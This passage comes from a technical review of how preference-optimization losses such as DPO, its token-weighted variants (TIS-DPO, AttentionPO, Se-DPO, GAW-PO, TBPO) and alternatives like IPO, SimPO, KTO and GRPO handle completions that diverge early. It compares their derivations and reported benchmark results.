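The third row is a useful control. The fine-tuned model wrote each losing answer in those pairs by continuing from the beginning of the winning one. Although the two answers shared an opening, training on these pairs worked slightly worse than training on the original pairs. Nothing ensured that the answers diverged at an important point, or that the continuation was much worse. Step-DPO differs in both respects because it places the branch at a known error.

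The gain on AlpacaEval also depends on the adjustment for length. The Llama model's answers were about a quarter shorter with the rewritten pairs, and its unadjusted win rate was 14.4%, compared with 14.8% for the original pairs. The adjusted figure is the better guide if judges tend to overrate long answers, but the model's score on ArenaHard also fell slightly.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps separate the effect of contrast from the effect of better text. GPT-4 added errors like the loser's to a copy of the winner, instead of improving the loser. This makes the two answers more alike and leaves the chosen text unchanged. With the token-weighted loss, the model trained on the original pairs scored 62.5 on question answering, 48.8 on mathematics and 17.7 on AlpacaEval.

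Pairing winners with degraded copies changed these scores to 64.6, 48.7 and 18.9, while pairing losers with rewritten versions raised them to 65.1, 49.6 and 22.4. Contrast alone therefore produced most of the gain in question answering, none of the gain in mathematics and about a quarter of the gain on AlpacaEval. These shares probably understate the value of contrast, because GPT-4 was poor at imitating natural errors. The degraded answers scored only 0.73 for similarity in meaning to the real losers, while the rewritten answers scored 0.88 for similarity to the real winners.

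The editor doesn't have to be GPT-4. The full method scored 64.6, 49.4 and 21.8 with Llama 3 70B Instruct as the editor. Llama was much larger than the models being trained, so the experiment does not show that a model could usefully rewrite its own answers.

### Why other researchers recommend distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from likelihood displacement. They advise developers to collect "sufficiently distinct preferences", and they found displacement in single-token pairs, the kind PTS produces. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues saw displacement especially in datasets where the two completions differ by only a few edits.

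Much of the conflict comes from "distinct" being used in different senses. Two completions can be similar in their wording, in the model's internal representation, or in their meaning, and each kind of similarity affects training differently.

When two completions share a long prefix, its tokens cancel out, which removes irrelevant tokens from the comparison. A long shared ending, however, can lower the chosen completion's probability. Edit distance does not distinguish shared prefixes from shared endings. PTS and Step-DPO avoid shared endings by stopping after the token or step that differs, but a revised answer in CLAIR or BMC usually continues after each edit.

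Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of differences in wording by dividing UltraFeedback's pairs into six groups by normalized edit distance and training a separate model on each. With ordinary DPO, moderately different pairs worked best. The win rate rose from 7.7% for the most similar pairs, at a distance of 0.57, to 10.5% at 0.73, then fell to 7.9% for the most different pairs, at 0.95.

The rewritten pairs show, however, that distance alone does not determine the win rate. After rewriting, the third group had a distance of 0.56, almost the same as the closest original group, but its win rate was 12.5%, nearly five points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the groups contain different prompts, but it suggests that answers an editor made similar on purpose are much more useful than answers that happen to be similar.

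Internal similarity predicts how far the chosen completion's probability will fall. The CHES score measures it for longer completions, but the score has nothing to say about pivotal tokens. Both tokens in such a pair follow the same text, so the model predicts them from the same hidden representation $S$, and

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S, S\rangle - \|S\|^2 = 0$$

for every pair. Any difference in risk must come from the tokens' unembeddings, and the risk is greater when these are similar, as they may well be for "(a)" and "(b)". DPO could then raise a third option, such as "(c)", that the pair doesn't mention.

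For longer edited answers, filtering by CHES conflicts with minimal revision. Suppose we average the hidden representations over tokens, so that length has no effect, and the averages for the two completions have equal norms. The score then reaches its maximum of zero when the averages are identical. A lightly edited answer and its original would score close to zero. Filtering by CHES keeps the lowest-scoring pairs, so it would discard the pairs that minimal revision is meant to produce.

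When the chosen completion loses probability, the meanings of the two completions affect which responses gain it. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the probability moved to a response with the opposite meaning mainly when the two completions had similar meanings, as two refusals do. Correct and incorrect steps in Step-DPO differ in meaning even if they share most of their words, so they are less like a pair of refusals than their edit distance suggests.

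Selecting distinct answers within each pair may not prevent displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair. The chosen answer became more likely, as did another answer with a similar meaning, and the rejected one became less likely. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen answers became less likely. They attribute part of this to similarities in meaning between answers in different pairs, through which a rejected answer to one prompt can affect the chosen answer to another.

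### What the experiments leave open

The phi-4 results show that a large set of single-token pairs can improve a model's answers, so displacement does not make such pairs useless. Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiments were a much harsher test. But phi-4's benchmark scores don't show whether its chosen tokens became more likely. The larger margins that Lai and colleagues report for Step-DPO don't show whether the chosen steps became more likely either, because a margin can grow while both steps become less likely.

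The CLAIR experiments suggest that closely matched pairs need some protection from displacement. Under ordinary DPO, the implicit rewards were high early in training and low later. Replacing DPO with APO-zero, which keeps the chosen answer's probability up, improved the average CLAIR result by 4.6 points on the June questions and 1.6 on the August ones, but slightly worsened the on-policy results. These scores also fit D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' explanation that CLAIR's chosen answers are better than the model's own, so making them more likely helps whether or not displacement would have occurred.

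PTS could help detect harmful displacement before training. The continuations it samples from the text just before a pivotal token begin with many different tokens, and the oracle has already marked each continuation right or wrong. Developers could group the continuations by first token and see whether the alternatives most likely to gain probability tend to lead to success. For edited answers, an experiment could vary the CHES score while keeping the prompts, the quality of the chosen text and the number of edits fixed. This would show whether the pairs that CHES filtering removes are harmful or are the ones the model learns most from.

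## Weighting tokens inside the loss

Token weighting changes how much each token counts in the loss. Unlike Pivotal Token Search and edited answers, it leaves the pairs unchanged, so developers can apply it to any existing preference dataset. It is meant to concentrate training on the few tokens that decided the preference, which hundreds of others can outweigh in DPO.

Each token's log-ratio gets a weight $\omega$, and the margin becomes

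$$u_\omega = \beta\left( \sum_{t=1}^{T_c} \omega^c_t\, a^c_t \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_r} \omega^r_t\, a^r_t \right).$$

DPO is the special case in which every weight is 1. In the basil example, the branch point accounts for 45% of the difference between the two log-ratios. Weighting the branch tokens by 2 and the tail tokens by 0.5 would raise that share to 77%.

The weight also multiplies the token's gradient, so a weight of 2 doubles that gradient. The token's log-probability won't necessarily change twice as much by the end of training, because half the change now adds the same amount to the margin.

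### What the original derivation loses

The DPO loss depends on a reward that equals beta times the log-ratio of two probability distributions. A weighted sum of token log-ratios does not generally have that form. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore describe their weighted loss as a surrogate that lacks DPO's exact link to the KL-penalized objective.

The Q-value argument shows where the link breaks. In an unweighted sum of implicit rewards, the values of unfinished texts cancel. In a weighted sum, they leave a remainder:

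$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t\, \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t\, r(s_t, y_t) - \omega_1 V^*(s_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (\omega_{t-1} - \omega_t)\, V^*(s_t).$$

The last term disappears if all the weights are equal. Otherwise it depends on the values of unfinished texts, which the two completions share only until they diverge. The earlier argument for DPO on divergent pairs is therefore no longer exact when the weights vary. *Se-DPO* acknowledges a similar problem in its derivation, where each position has its own normalizing sum and these sums stop canceling after the texts diverge.

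Huang and colleagues tried to preserve the derivation by putting the same weights into the KL penalty. Most of the original steps still work, but the objective no longer reduces to a KL divergence from an ideal policy, so its exact optimum is intractable. They proved that the policy implied by their loss is close to the true optimum when the weights are close to 1.

That guarantee is too loose to be of much use at realistic settings. It bounds the total variation distance between the two policies, which can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For 250-token answers, that requires the product of the largest deviation of a weight from 1 and the largest token log-ratio to be under about 0.001. In the paper's training data, the highest weight in a typical chosen completion is about 33, a deviation of about 32. The case for token weights therefore has to come from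 experiments.

### Weights from position

The simplest methods weight each token only by its position. D2PO, proposed in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, gives later tokens progressively less weight. If the weight shrinks by 2% with each token, it halves about every 34 tokens, and an arithmetic error at token 300 has a weight of 0.002.

This is a gradual version of the truncation that Qi and colleagues tested, and it also removes late evidence along with the noise. It treats an opening that settles the answer the same as an opening such as "Alright, so".

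### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *TIS-DPO* that equal token weights would be right for an imaginary dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward after any opening. To correct for the difference between real data and this ideal, they use importance sampling, a standard way to make samples from one distribution stand in for samples from another. They estimate each token's reward by comparing two models, one inclined toward good answers and one toward bad answers.

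If $\pi_+$ is the model inclined toward good answers and $\pi_-$ the other, the weight is

$$\omega_t = \exp\left(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\left(\log \frac{\pi_+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\right)\right).$$

Clamping the log-ratio between −0.5 and 1.5 prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating the loss. The constant $\mu$ is 1 for tokens in chosen completions and −1 for tokens in rejected ones. A token that the good model strongly favors therefore gets a weight of up to 4.5 in a chosen completion and as little as 0.22 in a rejected one. As a result, the loss strongly raises the probability of good tokens in chosen completions and penalizes them only lightly in rejected ones.

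The two models were built in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, uses one model with two prompts, such as instructions to be a harmless assistant and a harmful one. The second fine-tunes one copy on the chosen completions and another on the rejected ones. The third, which takes the most compute, trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO on reversed labels.

They tested all three sources of weights with Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. A safety classifier classified 74.4% of answers as safe after ordinary DPO, 75.9% with weights from prompts, 89.6% with weights from fine-tuned models and 96.7% with weights from DPO-trained models. Helpfulness scores barely changed.

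With all weights equal, the figure was 74.9%, so the choice of weights produced the gain. Random weights gave only 21%, but this control was unusually harsh because the weights ranged from the lower to the upper clamp limit. About a quarter of them would have been negative, which would have reversed the training effect on their tokens.

The researchers also report that the chosen completions' reward rose during training with the weights but fell under DPO. However, they plotted the weighted reward, which can rise while a completion's ordinary log-probability falls, so the plot doesn't show that the weights prevent likelihood displacement.

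cDPO and SePO also compare models. According to Huang and colleagues, cDPO contrasts a positive and a negative model, much as TIS-DPO does. SePO trains one model with DPO on part of the dataset and compares it with the reference model. Both use differences in log-probability as token rewards, so they depend on the theory that these differences track quality. The ProcessBench tests showed that this works much better for easy errors than for subtle ones.

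### Weights from a judge's attention

AttentionPO, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no second model. The model to be trained reads both completions and names the better one with a single letter. Language models compute attention weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. AttentionPO takes the last layer's attention weights from the letter to each token of the two completions and averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads. It then repeats this with the completions in the opposite order and averages the two results.

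AttentionPO then scales the weights in each completion to an average of 1. It resets the first token's weight to that average because models direct a lot of attention to the first token regardless of its content. In one of the two models tested, that token received 12.6% of the total.

The most heavily weighted tokens suggest that the judge attends to verdicts in the answers. For the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, seven of the top ten tokens in each group were words such as "Yes", "True" and "Negative". Such words may decide a classification question, but attention to a word doesn't prove that the word caused the judgment, and the researchers don't assume it does.

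The table shows results for two versions of Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval scores are length-adjusted win rates, ArenaHard scores are win rates, and MT-Bench scores are ratings from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini judged the answers on all three benchmarks.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 6.54 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | AttentionPO | 21.6 | 49.7 | 6.52 |
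| Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 54.0 | 6.73 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.8 | 52.1 | 7.19 |

AttentionPO beat DPO by more than ten points on one benchmark per model, a different one each time. The DPO models were existing checkpoints with their own settings, while the researchers chose AttentionPO's beta from four values. Without a run that used equal token weights and the same settings, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the attention weights.

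The quality of the judge affected the results. When the weaker model trained on attention from the Instruct model, its ArenaHard score rose from 49.7 to 58.2. When the Instruct model trained on attention from the weaker model, its score fell from 52.1 to 45.7.

### Weights that change during training

Se-DPO, from August 2026, takes its weights from the policy's own implicit rewards and updates them at every step. *Se-DPO* treats each implicit reward as a true token reward plus noise. For a fixed total signal, the noise in the margin is smallest when

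$$\omega_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the noise. Of two tokens with equally large rewards, the one with four times the noise variance should get a quarter of the weight.

Neither quantity is known, so the method substitutes the size of the token's current implicit reward for $|r_t|$ and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution for the noise. In a test on a small model, this entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training. A network with 16 hidden units combines the two inputs into a weight, and the method scales the weights in each completion to average 1. The first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO because the implicit rewards start at zero.

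This design risks reinforcing early mistakes. A token whose probability has already moved far tends to get a larger weight and therefore a larger update. The same preference loss also trains the small network, which can reduce that loss by giving more weight to tokens that already fit the labels, whether or not they made the answer better. The scaling limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

In the largest test, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Se-DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, and the length-adjusted rate from 38.2% to 47.4%. Its answers were 21% longer. On ArenaHard, the win rate rose from 36.2% to 43.3%.

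The MT-Bench score instead fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a second run with another reward model's labels, it fell from 8.0 to 7.4. The category scores for that run were above 9 for writing and humanities but only 3.9 for math, 4.6 for coding and 4.5 for reasoning. There is no matching breakdown for DPO, so the weights may not have caused the low scores in those categories. Still, the overall drop in MT-Bench scores is a reason not to rely on win rates alone.

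A control that froze the token weights after the opening phase scored 41.2% on AlpacaEval and 38.3% on ArenaHard, only slightly better than DPO. Weights set that early are probably poor, since only 33.6% of the tokens with the highest weights early in training were still in the top fifth at the end.

### Weights from gradient agreement

In October 2026, Dutulescu and colleagues proposed GAW-PO, which adjusts the penalty on a rejected token according to what else would change if training suppressed it. For example, if a rejected answer contains a correct formula, lowering the formula's probability changes parameters that also help the model write the chosen answer, so GAW-PO penalizes the formula less.

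The method computes the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and takes its inner product with two reference gradients, one from the paired chosen answer and one averaged over all chosen answers. It keeps the larger result, $s_t$. A large positive value means that suppressing the token would also suppress good text. The weight is

$$\omega^r_t = \sigma\left( -\frac{s_t}{\max_{i} |s_{i}|} \right),$$

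where the maximum runs over the tokens of the same rejected answer. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. To stop surprising tokens from dominating the reference gradients, the method divides each chosen token's gradient by $2(1-p)$, the size of its push on the logits.

GAW-PO targets the gradient entanglement that Yuan and colleagues identified as a cause of displacement. The inner product $\langle g_c, g_r \rangle$ is a sum over rejected tokens, and GAW-PO gives the smallest weights to the tokens that contribute most to it.

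The formula also weakens the rejected side as a whole. Its input lies between −1 and 1, so every rejected token's weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, with an average of 0.489. The shared prefix therefore no longer cancels. Each prefix token has a weight of 1 in the chosen completion and about half that in the rejected one, so the loss raises its probability. At the branch point, the loss now also lowers the logits of tokens that appear in neither completion, as supervised fine-tuning would. Both effects help protect the chosen completion, even if the individual weights are uninformative.

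The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, which was 0.97 points above DPO and 0.65 above TIS-DPO, the next-best method. It scored highest on eight benchmarks. Its largest gain over DPO was 4.4 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but it scored 3.5 points below DPO on GPQA.

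This comparison is flawed because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. When the researchers varied beta with the same learning rate for both methods, the two performed similarly at the higher values. DPO did best at a beta of about 0.02 and deteriorated quickly as beta fell further, losing almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.82 at 0.002, better than DPO at any beta.

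To find out why, they trained two controls at a beta of 0.002. One gave every rejected token the average weight of 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient agreement | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| Equal, at 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.51 |

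Most of the protection at low beta came from halving the penalty, which uses no information about individual tokens. Choosing the tokens added another 2.09 points, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+. The HumanEval+ score is also sensitive to details of the method. A version that grouped the chosen answers' gradients into two clusters, instead of averaging them all, scored only 63.01. The controls did about as well as GAW-PO on the four mathematics benchmarks.

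The example weights are more encouraging. In a rejected chemistry answer, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. Weights also tended to be higher where an answer first went wrong than on the words that followed from the error.

### Changing the objective instead of the weights

Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO), from 2024, leaves every token's weight at 1 but changes the objective. At each point in the text, it asks which next token would be best if the reference model wrote everything afterward. It then compares completions by their advantages, where a token's advantage is its expected reward minus the average over the reference model's choices. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, write this advantage under the reference model in terms of the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

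$$A(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

In the earlier example, "in" and "cold" were equally likely and led to rewards of 1 and 0. With a beta of 1, their log-ratios were +0.38 and −0.62. Adding the KL term of 0.12 to each gives the correct advantages, +0.5 and −0.5.

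The KL term at each token depends only on the text before it, so it cancels between the two completions in the shared prefix and at the branch point. TDPO therefore differs from DPO only in the tails. If the policy has moved further from the reference model in the rejected tail than in the chosen one, the correction reduces the margin, so the loss discourages such movement.

Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, makes a larger change. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula once, to the two totals. TBPO applies it at every position, comparing the first token of one completion with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter one ends. In its simplest form, the loss at position $t$ is

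$$-\log \sigma\Big( \beta\,(a^c_t - a^r_t) + \beta \log Z(s^c_t) - \beta \log Z(s^r_t) \Big),$$

and the total is the average over positions. The term $\beta \log Z$ represents the value of the text so far. If the chosen completion is already ahead, the formula gives less credit to its next token. One version, TBPO-Q, predicts this term with a small added network. The other, TBPO-A, replaces it with the KL term from TDPO. In their experiments, the researchers replaced the logistic function with a more flexible one from the same family, known as Bregman divergences.

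In the basil example, TBPO compares "in" with "cold", then "fresh" with "and", then "water" with "dry". Only "in" and "cold" are alternatives in the same context. After the branch point, TBPO pairs tokens only because they have the same position number, and the phi-4 report calls this kind of comparison not very meaningful. The correction for different contexts is meant to make these comparisons valid.

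The preference model behind TBPO is also inconsistent when applied to whole answers. It multiplies the probabilities at all positions, so an answer wins only if it wins at every position. If two answers are equally good at each of 100 positions, the model gives each a probability of $0.5^{100}$ of beating the other, although one of them must win. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a surrogate that builds up an answer from progressively better openings.

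It nevertheless performed well. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and grade-school math.

| Method | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DPO | 66.24 |
| TIS-DPO | 66.82 |
| TDPO | 67.91 |
| TBPO without the correction for context | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 70.50 |

About half of TBPO's gain over DPO disappeared without the correction. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that differences in context after the branch point matter in practice. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, where TBPO-Q scored 60.95 and DPO scored 59.30.

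### Results outside the original papers

Other groups have also used several of these methods as baselines in their own experiments, which are less likely to favor them. The table compares each method with DPO in the same study.

| Method | Tested by | Measure | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Liu, Bai and colleagues (its own paper) | Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| TIS-DPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Six benchmarks, Llama 3 8B | 66.24 | 66.82 |
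| TIS-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | 11 benchmarks, OLMo 3 7B | 41.02 | 41.34 |
| TDPO | Liu, Bai and colleagues | Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| TDPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Six benchmarks, Llama 3 8B | 66.24 | 67.91 |
| TDPO | Huang and colleagues | AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 12.0% |
| TI-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | 11 benchmarks, OLMo 3 7B | 41.02 | 40.91 |
| TI-DPO | Huang and colleagues | AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 9.9% |

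TI-DPO weights each token by combining a bell-shaped function of its position with the gradient of the model's output with respect to that token. TI-DPO and TDPO both scored very low on AlpacaEval, probably more because of the settings than the methods. Huang and colleagues tried only two values of beta for each method and don't know what caused the poor results.

TIS-DPO gained 22 points in its original tests but less than one when other groups tested it. These results aren't strictly comparable because the measures differ, and safety preferences may depend on a few dangerous words that are easy to detect by contrasting models. For general ability, the independent results suggest a small benefit.

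The newest methods show the same contrast. The gains of about ten points come from AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, while GAW-PO gained about one point on questions with checkable answers. A slight improvement in tone throughout an answer can turn many narrow losses into wins in judged comparisons, but a math score changes only when the final answer does. Judged scores also depend heavily on the setup. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and similar pairs, DPO's ArenaHard win rate was 54.0% in the AttentionPO study and 30.4% in the Se-DPO study. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test GAW-PO on judged benchmarks, so it is unknown whether it would have shown a large gain there.

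### Conflicting principles and their costs

The methods can weight the same token in opposite ways. Suppose the models have learned to disfavor the harmful "(a)" in the correct solution that Abdin and colleagues examined. TIS-DPO would reduce its weight, because it gives less weight to chosen tokens with low rewards. Se-DPO would tend to increase its weight, because it uses the size of the implicit reward and ignores the sign. The loss would then increase the probability of a harmful token even more strongly. GAW-PO would leave the weight at 1, as it does for every chosen token.

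The two papers also disagree about how far the policy should be able to move from the reference model on important tokens. The derivation by Huang and colleagues gives these tokens a stronger KL penalty, because a high reward makes the policy more likely to exploit them. *Se-DPO* argues for a weaker penalty, so that the policy can move further there. Yet both losses multiply an important token's log-ratio by a large weight, which is consistent with a stronger penalty. By *Se-DPO*'s own formula for the implicit reward, a weaker penalty should make the multiplier smaller, so its loss uses the reciprocal of the weight its derivation implies.

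A third disagreement is over when to compute the weights. TIS-DPO, AttentionPO and GAW-PO compute them once, before the main training run. Se-DPO's control with frozen weights suggests that this loses most of the benefit, but that control froze weights based on the policy's early implicit rewards, whereas weights based on a judge's attention or a gradient comparison may be informative from the start.

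D2PO's position weights add almost no computation. Se-DPO lengthened a training run from 97 to 104 minutes, and AttentionPO needs two extra passes of the model over each pair, without gradients. The best version of TIS-DPO requires two additional DPO runs to build the contrasting models. GAW-PO's weights took about 63 GPU-hours to compute, compared with 40 for a training run, though developers can reuse the weights in later runs on the same dataset.

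### Whether weighting helps most when completions diverge early

None of these studies reports its gains separately for pairs that diverge early and pairs that diverge late. Their average gains therefore can't show whether token weights solve the problem described in the phi-4 report or improve training for some other reason, such as a weaker penalty on rejected text.

The indirect evidence is mixed. TBPO's correction for context, which acts only after two completions diverge, added about two points. But GAW-PO's choice of tokens made almost no difference in mathematics, where it should have helped most if the main benefit came from finding a few decisive tokens among many neutral ones.

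To test this directly, researchers could sort the pairs in one dataset by the length of their shared prefix, then train on each group twice, once with informative token weights and once with equal weights that have the same average. The groups would need similar completion lengths and similar gaps in quality within pairs. Independently sampled answers often diverge within a few words, so researchers might have to create the late-diverging pairs by having a model continue from partway through an existing answer.

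## Other losses and reinforcement learning as alternatives

Developers can also replace the DPO loss instead of reweighting its tokens. The best-known replacements, IPO, SimPO and KTO, still score a completion by adding up its token log-probabilities, so they do little to improve the comparison when completions diverge early. Reinforcement learning can average over many new completions for each prompt, but its most common form gives every token in a completion the same credit.

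### IPO, SimPO and KTO

Under DPO, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target instead. Let $d$ be the chosen completion's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The IPO loss for one pair, as given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( d - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2.$$

With a beta of 0.1, IPO's target for $d$ is 5. In the basil example, $d$ is 1.540, so IPO would push the two completions further apart. If $d$ exceeded 5, IPO would pull them back together. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting when preferences are deterministic. The pairs from Pivotal Token Search have deterministic preferences.

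The gradient of the IPO loss is $2\big(d - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)(g_c - g_r)$. The factor $g_c - g_r$ is the same as in DPO, so the shared prefix still cancels and every tail token adds its own update. IPO changes only the size of the update for the pair as a whole. Its target for $d$, $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, is also the same for pairs of any length. A single-token pair reaches a $d$ of 5 when the relative odds of the two tokens have changed by a factor of 148, while two 250-token completions reach it with an average log-probability shift of 0.01 per token.

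Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model and divides each log-probability by the completion's length. *GPO* gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{T_c} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_r} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma \right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a lead that the chosen completion should have. Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of length, but it doesn't make a decisive token easier to find. In the earlier noise calculation, the noise from the tails was about twice the signal from the branch point. With completions of equal length, SimPO divides both by the same amount, so the ratio doesn't change.

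SimPO divides each completion's log-probability by its length, so the shared prefix no longer cancels when the lengths differ. In an average UltraFeedback pair, the chosen completion is about a seventh longer, so each prefix token counts for slightly more in the rejected completion. SimPO therefore lowers the prefix's probability, with a coefficient about a seventh as large as the one on the chosen completion's tokens after the prefix.

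Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each completion has its own label, good or bad, and the loss draws on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains against losses. In its usual form, the loss for one completion is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_{+}\big(1 - \sigma(\beta h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y) - \beta z)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ \lambda_{-}\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z - \beta h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

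The baseline $z$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and the constants $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ weight good and bad completions. KTO suits feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, where most prompts have only one answer. With only one answer there is no branch point, so the loss never compares a token with a direct alternative. The loss still gives every token in a completion the same coefficient.

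### A controlled comparison of eight losses

Papers that propose a new loss usually report that it beats DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested such claims by comparing eight losses with the same starting models, data and search over settings. They tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each loss.

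The losses are either pairwise, which depend on the difference between the two completions' scores, or pointwise, which push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. The table shows win rates on ArenaHard after training on UltraFeedback, and win rates on Reddit summaries with a smaller model.

| Loss | Type | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
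| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 87.2 |

The ArenaHard scores have margins of error of about two points, so the four pairwise losses are nearly tied. Each of them beat all four pointwise losses, and the same was true with Mistral 7B. On the easier summarization task, only ASFT fell clearly behind.

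Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. A pointwise loss can fall when the scores of all completions for a prompt move together, even though their ranking doesn't improve. Such a shift cancels out in a pairwise loss and doesn't reduce it. The researchers did not test KTO, which also scores completions one at a time.

None of the eight losses is designed to identify the important tokens, so the comparison can't show how much that would help. It does suggest that changing the shape of the loss brings only small gains. Lambert likewise considers the choice of loss far less important than the starting model and the data.

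### Learning from many answers to each prompt

In reinforcement learning, a reward model or an automatic check scores each of the policy's answers as a whole. Explicit reward models generally score answers better than DPO's implicit reward does, but the learning algorithm still has to divide the credit among the tokens.

PPO assigns credit to individual tokens using its value network, which estimates the expected reward of unfinished text. If the estimate rises after a token, that token gets credit. Of the alternatives in this section, PPO addresses the problem of divergent completions most directly, because the network can evaluate a choice without a second completion that contains the alternative. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are.

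Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a single advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Leaving aside the terms that keep training stable, GRPO moves the parameters in the direction $\sum_i A_i\, g_i$, where $A_i$ is answer $i$'s advantage and $g_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability.

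Suppose a group has two answers, one correct with a reward of 1 and one wrong with a reward of 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update points in the direction $g_c - g_r$, exactly as in DPO. In a larger group with the same two rewards, the direction is the average gradient of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. DPO would move in the same direction at the start of training if it paired every correct answer with every wrong one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) similarly proved in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that GRPO with such rewards is a form of preference optimization between two groups of answers.

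GRPO also compares divergent texts, but it averages over more of them. Suppose that five of eight solutions begin with "Factor" and four of those are correct, while the other three begin with "Expand" and one of those is correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. The advantages add up to +0.875 for the "Factor" solutions and −0.875 for the "Expand" solutions, so the update favors "Factor". If DPO instead used one correct and one wrong solution picked at random, the pair would favor "Factor" 53% of the time and "Expand" 7% of the time. In the other 40%, both solutions would begin with the same word, so the pair would give no information about which first word is better.

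This averaging works best near the start of an answer, where several samples share the same text. After a few more branches, each sample usually has a prefix that no other sample shares, so all its remaining tokens have the same advantage.

### How GRPO suppresses useful tokens

Deng and colleagues found that this uniform credit can cause a problem similar to likelihood displacement. They had small models write eight answers to each math question, kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers, and made one GRPO update per question, starting from the original model each time. For some questions, the update made the correct answers less likely or barely more likely, which the researchers call lazy likelihood displacement.

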